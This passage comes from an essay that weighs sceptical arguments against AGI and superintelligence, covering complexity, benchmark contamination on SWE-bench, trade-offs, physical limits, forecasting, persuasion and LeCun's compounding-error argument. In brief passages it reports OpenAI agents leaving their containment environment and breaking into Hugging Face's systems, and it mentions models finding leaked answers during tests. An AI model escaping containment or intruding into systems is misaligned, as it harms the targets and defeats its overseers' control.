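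In a related argument, Simon notes that forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves like hurricanes in general. In the same way, it may be impossible to copy one person's mind exactly, which would rule out living forever as software. But AGI requires only a new system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human being.

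Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that the complexity itself produces intelligence. Simon thinks this deserves consideration, but he sees no clear reason why software could not have the seven features. Neural network training, for example, is non-ergodic, since it often gets stuck in one region of possible settings and never visits the others. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that a trained model computes its outputs deterministically. That is true of many systems in use, but determinism does not rule out complexity as they define it, because a chaotic process can be fully deterministic.

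### People also work with limited knowledge

Rapaport repeatedly asks why an AI system must do better than people. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while he would accept cars that cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. They count it as a failure if a machine misses a pun or gives a routine reply to an urgent cry for help, but people sometimes do both. He also suspects that a complete model of the world would be a hindrance, because anyone who tried to attend to everything could not act.

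Simon sometimes overstates what Landgrebe and Smith ask for. He takes "adequate" to mean "perfect", while they want a model good enough to engineer a system that meets stated requirements. But his objection does not depend on that reading. If people cope with complex surroundings, he argues, they do so with rough and often faulty approximations, so rough approximations are enough. If people don't cope, then coping cannot be a condition for human-level intelligence. He adds that computer models are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

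In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human brain differs from machines because it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. People do handle surprises well, often from far fewer examples than current AI systems need. But millions of years of evolution and a long childhood are a form of preparation. Landgrebe and Smith also don't explain how the brain responds adequately to these processes. If it does so without an adequate model of its surroundings, that is evidence that a physical system doesn't need such a model.

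Conversation has been the most direct test of Landgrebe and Smith's claims so far. Rapaport quotes their book as saying that nobody could "even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. In 2023, Rapaport thought it arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding what it wrote. Landgrebe and Smith now describe large language models as partial models of a complex system, and give mostly correct syntax as an example of what such models capture. But chatbots can also explain tax forms and find faults in programs, which takes more than correct syntax.

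Rapaport also remarks that a machine that handled emergencies badly and missed puns "might still 'rule the world'". He was partly joking, but the remark weakens the book's reassurance, because a machine can be dangerous even if it falls short of people in some ways.

### The evidence from programming tests

Supporters of AGI often answer theoretical objections by pointing to rising benchmark scores. Landgrebe and Smith respond that many of these scores are inflated. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from public projects. An AI system receives a program and a description of what is wrong with it, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Leading systems had scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked.

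OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

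Landgrebe and Smith are right that the 59.4% figure is evidence against the benchmark. But most of these flaws cause correct work to be marked wrong, which lowers scores and is a reason to think the benchmark understated what AI systems could do. The figure also covers only a selection of problems that OpenAI's model tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems out of the benchmark's 500.

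OpenAI's other finding does help Landgrebe and Smith's case. The problems and their solutions were public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. This is contamination, meaning that the training data included test material. One OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for about six percentage points of the model's score, and contamination may have helped on others too.

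Landgrebe and Smith then discuss SWE-bench Pro, which they say was built from private commercial code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that harder problems explain some of the gap, but call the contrast striking.

Their description is not quite right. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 problems into three sets: 731 public problems, 858 held back for later checks, and 276 from start-ups' private code. The score of about 23% was on the public set, so it does not show how AI systems perform on code they could not have seen.

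OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the first score did not mark a fixed limit. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of these problems are broken, and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. An automated review with a human check found 200 broken problems, and experienced engineers found 249. Some of the faults cause correct answers to be rejected, and others let incomplete fixes pass because the tests check too little.

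However, the broken problems cannot explain the rise. A score of 80.3% means the AI system solved about 587 problems. Even if it passed all 249 broken problems in the higher count, it must still have solved at least 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%.

Contamination is harder to exclude, because the public problems had been available for months. OpenAI had found some signs of it in SWE-bench Pro, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. A system can also find answers during the test. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered the official test set-up so that its model could not look up solutions in the code's change history. Some of the 57-point rise may therefore come from leaked answers, and the published figures don't show how much.

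The private problems are a better test. The best model that Deng and colleagues tried on them in 2025 solved 17.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 15.7% of them, compared with 41.8% of the public problems. These results support Landgrebe and Smith better than the figure they used, although the commercial programs may simply be harder to work with.

Even so, 17.8% is about 49 problems, from a benchmark whose tasks can take a professional hours or days, in code that was probably absent from the training data. This is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, at the end of their paper, that machines will prove unable to cope with sequences missing from their training data if researchers keep test material secret and constantly renew it. They also acknowledge that AI systems make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist contamination, and that a flawed benchmark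 cannot prove AGI impossible. They could reply that private code resembles public code, so solving problems in it is not coping with something new, but most of what people do at work also resembles something they have done before.

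## Arguments that intelligence has a ceiling or cannot be ranked

Other sceptics accept that machines can become very capable, but doubt that one could be far more intelligent than people. Some think the comparison makes no sense because nobody can rank minds by intelligence. Others think that intelligence has a limit not far above the human level, or that extra intelligence soon stops being much use.

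### Many kinds of ability

Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that every mind is a bundle of abilities, some strong and some weak. If intelligence were a single quantity, he writes, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, and nobody has found such a ranking. Squirrels can remember for years where they hid thousands of acorns, which people cannot do.

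He expects machines to beat people at many things, as calculators already do. But he believes that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. He compares this to physical work, where some machines can outrun anyone and others can outlift anyone, but after two hundred years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

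Kelly is right that a ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose a test gives marks out of ten for memory and planning. A machine gets 9 and 3, and a person gets 4 and 8. If the two abilities count equally, the machine and the person tie at 6. If memory counts for 70% of the total, the machine wins by 7.2 to 5.2, and if planning counts for 70%, the person wins by 6.8 to 4.8.

But a machine that scored 9 on both would rank higher whatever the weights. Russell first replies that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standard. He adds that the worry doesn't depend on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's argument people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell writes that this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, because they survive only as long as people let them.

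The claim about chimpanzees' memory is open to dispute, since people do much better at the same tasks with practice, but Kelly's example of squirrels would support Russell's point equally well. Russell's reply shows that one species can control another even if nobody can rank the two overall, because a few abilities, such as language and planning, determine which has control. It does not show that anyone will build a superintelligent machine.

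In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the case against ranking without drawing Kelly's conclusion. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they agree that any formula for a single score would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks and bad at others that people find easy. However, they argue that silly mistakes do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as a dolphin would be wrong to judge people's intelligence by how badly they echolocate.

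Kelly's point came up again in 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney said that there is "no single ladder" of intelligence for humans and machines, and that the attack showed a security failure at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence. They may well be right about both, but being unable to say whether the agents were smarter than Hugging Face's staff did not make the company any safer.

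### Trade-offs and the "no free lunch" theorem

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives Kelly's point about trade-offs a more formal basis in his essay *superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017. He starts from David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better on one class of problems must therefore do worse on others.

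Predicting coin flips is a simple case. Suppose every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Whatever has come up so far, half of the possible sequences continue with heads and half with tails, so any rule for guessing will be right half the time on average. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads.

Hoel acknowledges that the theorems cover every conceivable problem, however unlikely, so he relies on a looser principle that getting better at some things makes a system worse at others. He argues that evolution could never produce an organism that is hardier than a tardigrade, multiplies faster than bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas, though such an organism is easy to describe. Likewise, he argues, no single brain or network could do all of the following: play perfect Go, tell funny stories, bluff at poker, factor enormous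 numbers and plan world domination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the argument from the theorem in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He uses a rule for predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

Pr[next flip is heads] = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips. A specialist that always predicted 73% would do slightly better on this coin, but terribly on one that lands heads 7% of the time, whereas the rule would learn either rate. With a fair coin, the rule soon settles near 50% and loses very little accuracy. Its generality makes it only slightly less accurate because real coins land heads at a stable rate, which the rule can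 learn. The world has many such regularities, and a learner that can pick up more kinds of them will do better at most problems that actually occur.

One of Hoel's readers also objected in the comments that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of tasks, so the theorem evidently allows large differences in general ability. The reader argued that trade-offs become unavoidable only for a system that is already as good as any could be, and that people may be a long way from that. The reader added that an AI system can change its software to suit a task, whereas a living thing is mostly stuck with its body.

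In a note he later added to the essay, Hoel still thinks superintelligence is impossible, but he grants that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime. That weakens his argument considerably, because if trade-offs do not stop a machine from matching people in every area, he needs another reason to think they would stop it soon afterwards.

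### Body, culture and environment

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. It argues against the idea that an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people.

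Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and particular problems to solve, as well as a brain. A human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. People with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that improving only an AI system's "brain" would achieve little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory.

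Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience, but sees no reason to think that gaining it must take long. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became far better than any human player. He also argues that the achievements of the cleverest people don't show what is possible, because human brains are all much alike. He points out that people have walked on the Moon, though even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket.

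Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky, because its rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. Large language models are perhaps a better answer to Chollet because, unlike a child raised in the jungle, they learn from text that contains much of the culture he said a mind requires.

Chollet expected superhuman AI to be created, but he denied that a single machine could quickly build something greater than itself. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote, "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that self-improvement is real but typically does not explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

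Chollet now works on general intelligence and co-founded the ARC Prize, which runs tests meant to measure progress towards it. He said that training on ever more data had "plateaued on true generalization" in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*. His next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. He said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (spring 2026) that the best models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a score of 62.7% on its standard set-up. By Chollet's standard, that rise is real progress towards AGI, though the foundation does not claim that the model is AGI.

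### How close the brain is to physical limits

Kelly also argues that nothing physical is infinite, and asks why the limit on intelligence could not be the human level. Limits certainly exist, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh mentions the speed of light in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He suggests that complex systems may also have limits that nobody can derive from physics. For example, primates with bigger brains live in larger groups, which implies that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to its limit, but little reason to think the limit is far above it.

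Some of the physical quantities are easy to compare. The figures below are rounded, and the one for the brain's computing power, which comes from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, is very uncertain. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was probably enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and treated anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as plausible.

| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
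| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts (one Nvidia H100 chip) |
| Calculation | perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (the same chip) |
| Switching rate | up to a few hundred times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres per second | 200 million metres per second (optical fibre) |

On these figures, the brain is about 35 times more efficient than the chip. But the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on what a person eats, and a computer has neither restriction. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

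Signals travel much faster in computers than in brains. A signal would take about a thousandth of a second to cross the brain, even along the fastest nerve fibres. Light in an optical fibre travels more than 200 kilometres in that time, so parts of a computer in different cities can exchange signals about as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one binary digit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, nearly seven million times as much. One operation involves many digits, so the real gap is smaller, but at a thousand digits per operation the brain would still use several thousand times the minimum.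 Present chips also use far more than the minimum.

None of this shows that anyone knows how to turn the spare capacity into intelligence. Walsh says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. But speed is more useful to a system that can already do the work. If an AI system could do an engineer's job a hundred times faster than she does, it would finish a year of her work in under four days. Yudkowsky argues that the mere existence of a limit is not reassuring, since a supernova's heat is also finite but a fireproof suit would not protect against it.

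### Problems that thinking alone cannot solve

A machine might be far more intelligent than people and still achieve little more than they do. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that far greater intelligence must lead to far greater achievements. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading and reasoning alone, because the answer depends on experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

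Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, made a similar case in autumn 2026 in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a Bloomberg column that The Korea Times carried. He was responding to both the hope that AI will cure all diseases and the fear that it will seize control. Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's almost $2 billion cost. About 80% went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that made the uranium and plutonium.

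Mukunda's other main example is the race to build an aeroplane. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and designed an aircraft that the pilot had to keep correcting, like a bicycle. Mukunda concludes that intelligence is powerful where feedback is quick and clear, as in programming and mathematics, and weak where feedback is slow, as in cancer research.

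Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of bottleneck, called Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Say that a new drug takes ten years, three for designing it and seven for testing it on people. If AI made the design instantaneous, s would be infinite and the whole process would speed up by a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. The patients in a five-year trial would still have to be followed for five years.

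Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but better thinking can change what goes into it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only eight in ten failed, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs without running any faster. Mukunda says that intelligence might improve the "hit rate", but he gives this effect little weight. The Manhattan Project can also support the opposite conclusion. The plants cost far more than the physicists, but they would have been useless for making a bomb without the physics, and they took only a few years to build.

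A more serious problem with taking reassurance from this argument is that slow feedback may delay many of the benefits people hope for from AI while doing much less to delay some of the harms. The argument works best for projects such as curing cancer, where an experiment can take years. But someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether the attempt worked, and Mukunda himself lists programming among the areas where AI is strongest. A scammer gets an answer from each victim within minutes.

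### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Claims that intelligence has a ceiling are usually too vague to test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more specific one in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. If people are already close to the best possible performance at these tasks, even a much more intelligent machine could do only slightly better.

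When they published the essay, skilled human forecasters were still clearly better than AI. The human forecasters remained ahead in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, launched a continuous comparison of AI and human forecasts. The company projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The gap has since narrowed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions. Parity here means the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' results. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth,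 according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Cup does not closely match the prediction. Its questions cover all sorts of events, including the Pope's travel plans. Luck also affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants, and the more AI systems enter, the more likely one is to get lucky. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, describes such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. A team of top forecasters pooling their judgement would also be harder to beat than individuals.

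ForecastBench is a better comparison, but matching people is not the same as outperforming them. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the systems were worse than the best superforecasters.

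So the forecasting half of the prediction has not clearly failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but for forecasting only "soon-to-be falsified" seems fair. If AI systems stay level with superforecasters for years, that would be evidence of a ceiling, though one well above most people's ability. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

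Forecasting also shows how developers can avoid waiting for feedback. A person who wants to learn from a forecast has to wait for the event, and cannot forget the outcome and try again. AI companies can have a system predict a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. This method is limited to events that have already happened, but there are many of them.

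The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than lay people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers were 19 people from a British fundraising firm who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a further study, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

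These differences are large, and the canvassers surely count as trained humans. But they had to persuade people in writing, and most of their experience was presumably in talking to people. A canvasser's voice and face may help a good deal on a doorstep. Still, much fraud and political campaigning also takes place in writing, where AI would have the same advantage as in the experiment.

The bigger mismatch is that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing an opinion is not an action, and although giving to charity is an action that costs money, most donors would not say it harmed them. People may be much harder to talk into something they would regret, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that. Pushing volunteers to hand over their savings would be unethical, but a researcher could give them a few dollars and have AI and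 experienced salespeople each try to talk them into a plainly bad bet.

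## Arguments that present methods cannot reach human level

Many AI researchers think that machines could one day match or surpass people, but that the industry is building them the wrong way. Nearly all the leading AI companies rely on large language models. The best-known critic of this approach is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start AMI Labs.

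In March 2026, LeCun said that language models were becoming very good at writing code and would be useful in many areas, but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (Wired, quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). At a conference in June, he said that building better language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). The June remark is a milder claim, since a slow way would still reach human-level intelligence.

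In a New Year interview for 2026 with the South Korean business daily 아시아경제, Gary Marcus said that language models are pattern recognisers that do well on material resembling their training data and make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. He believes AGI is possible, but only if researchers combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules and logic. He also thinks it will take ideas nobody has had yet.

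*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that people mistake high benchmark scores for general intelligence, which originally meant flexible competence in new situations. That is a fair point about the word, but calling a system a "statistical approximation" of intelligence sets no limit on what it can do. By November 2026, Marcus (2026) was arguing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* mainly that language models might not become reliable fast enough to justify the money spent on them, which is a weaker claim than that they cannot become reliable.

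### Who does the hard part

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that people do most of the work credited to AI. They choose the problem, the training data, the network design and the prompt, and the machine only adjusts numbers until its error is small. An AGI would have to make those choices itself.

Roitblat illustrates what machines lack with a chessboard puzzle. A board has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes can cover it, each covering two adjacent squares. If two opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try millions of arrangements and find that none works. A person might notice that opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible.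 Roitblat accepts that language models can repeat this solution because people have written about it, but he predicted that they would not be able to solve such "insight problems" when no answer was known.

This prediction has fared badly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports that an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. He also reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that others have since verified it. Roitblat could reply that a person chose the problem and took part in the second proof, and that proofs have an exact test of correctness, which most of the problems people face lack. But the chessboard puzzle is also mathematics,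 and his claim was about finding answers that nobody had written down.

Roitblat also wrote that models so dependent on people "cannot escape control". But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first left the environment meant to contain them. People had set the agents' task and built their tools, so a system can depend on people in all the ways Roitblat lists and still do something its makers did not intend.

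### The AAAI survey

The most cited figure for this view comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

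The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may well be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and perhaps of those with the strongest opinions. AAAI warned about this bias in its results on physical AI.

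Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as one about large language models, but it covered all current approaches, and only whether scaling them up would work. A researcher who expected AGI within five years, but only after one more important discovery, could therefore have answered "very unlikely". Respondents also answered before nearly all the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

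Respondents do not seem to have dismissed AGI. The Decoder reports that 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. If the same people answered both questions, at least 58% of them doubted that scaling would work and also wanted public control of privately developed AGI. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, a TechSpot article by zohaibahd, reports that Stuart Russell, who served on the panel, has called the vast investment in scaling misplaced. He evidently sees no conflict between that opinion and his warnings about superintelligence.

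### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known technical argument concerns the way language models write. A model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

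Pr[correct] = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%. LeCun told a seminar at New York University in September 2025 that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Writing one token at a time does not in itself restrict what a model can write. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives the usual defence, which is that the probability of any text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore produce a flawless proof or novel. LeCun's argument is about imperfect predictors, which are the only ones anyone can build.

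Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes the same error rate at every position, independent errors, and no repair of errors. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption about repair makes the biggest difference. If a system repairs 95% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 per token, and the chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a lasting error rises from 37% to about 95%.

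| Length in tokens | Correct with no repair | Correct if 95% of errors are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 61% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

A model that repairs 19 of every 20 errors can write a text 20 times as long with the same risk of a permanent error. That risk still grows with length, so LeCun would be right that a long enough answer fails.

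Miranda describes another possibility, in which no error is permanent. At each step, a system that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. Over time, the chance of being on track settles at r / (e + r). If e is 0.001 and r is 0.05, that chance is about 98%, and it doesn't keep falling as the text gets longer. Miranda treats the choice between these models as a question for experiment and doesn't report a result.

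People also rely on correcting their mistakes. A novelist who makes a mistake every thousand words can still publish a clean book because she and her editor reread it. A programmer can run tests, and so can an AI system, which can also start again. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success, which a reliable test can identify. These methods work much less well for a business strategy or a diplomatic negotiation, where no quick test exists and a system may approve its own mistakes, so LeCun's argument is stronger there.

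A more recent paper, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), measures how far an output is from a reference text of the same length. It assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which critics dispute. Suppose a model writes that a bridge can carry 12 tonnes, then corrects an error in its calculation and changes the figure to 14. Under that assumption, the first figure still counts against the output, even though an engineer who reads to the end gets the right answer.

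*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions the constant error rate instead. It proposes that a few key tokens determine whether a long text holds together, and that the others are nearly always right. Concentrating the errors in a few tokens does not by itself raise the chance of success. Fifty key tokens that each fail 2% of the time give a 36% chance, about the same as a thousand tokens that each fail 0.1% of the time. But the paper also claims that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, which would improve the odds for long texts. If a text ten times as long had only twice as many key tokens, the chance of success would fall from 37% to 14%, rather than to 0.005%.

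Theory gives LeCun some support. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that the usual training method can avoid this build-up of errors if the model can represent the true pattern in the data exactly. Real models can't, and the paper finds that errors may then grow with the length of the text. But this growth does not establish a limit on what AI can do. AI systems already fix faults in large programs, which can take many thousands of tokens. If one error in every thousand tokens went uncorrected, they would almost never succeed, so they must either make errors much less often or correct most of them.

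### Proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Language models sometimes present falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore proved that no language model can avoid this entirely. Their method resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. They number all possible language models and all possible questions, then define the "correct" answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a small change to the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

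The proof is valid, but Xu and his colleagues chose the answers to its questions so that the models would get them wrong. The proof gives no reason to expect errors about medicine or engineering, and no estimate of how often they would occur. It applies equally to all other computer programs, including any that LeCun builds. If the brain is a computer, the proof applies to people too, and so cannot show that machines will fall short of them.

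Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a more practical result in September 2025. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. A fact that appears just once in the training data is hard to tell from a plausible mistake. Kalai's team proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data.

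Kalai and his colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up. They blame much of the problem on how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than one that says "I don't know". They suggest deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would add p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so guessing would raise the score only when p was above 75%.

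Experts make mistakes too, and a doctor who doesn't remember a dose looks it up. To reach expert level, a system needs an error rate about as low as an expert's on the same work, and some sense of when to check. Neither proof shows that this is impossible.

### Learning on the job

Sceptics also name abilities that language models lack. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel's list included continuous learning, long-term planning, memory of past events and an understanding of physical reality.

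The inability to keep learning is perhaps the most serious limitation. Training sets a model's parameters, which normally stay fixed after release. A model can use whatever is in its current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its parameters. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes a "robot college student test" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Language models fail it because nobody can put them through college. Nick Bostrom, who takes superintelligence very seriously, made the same complaint in 2026. According to The Week, he compared using AI to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

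Developers have partial remedies. Many AI products can save notes about a user or project and read them at the start of the next task, and models can now take in very long documents at once. Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier is always late, but much less well for skill, since nobody becomes a good surgeon by reading a colleague's notes each morning. Companies also release new models every few months and can train them on what went wrong with earlier ones, so a better-trained model soon replaces one that, like Bostrom's recruit, never gains experience.

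This gap is real and probably explains part of the difference between AI's test results and its usefulness in offices. Someone who treats it as permanent needs a reason to think that researchers cannot close it, and neither Bostrom nor the AAAI panel claims to have one. The gap is also less reassuring for short tasks, because an attacker who needs a few hours to break into a company's network does not need an assistant with long-term memory.

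### Learning from few examples

LeCun often contrasts the roughly 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the years and billions of dollars AI companies have spent on self-driving cars. Sceptics conclude that present methods learn too slowly ever to produce general intelligence.

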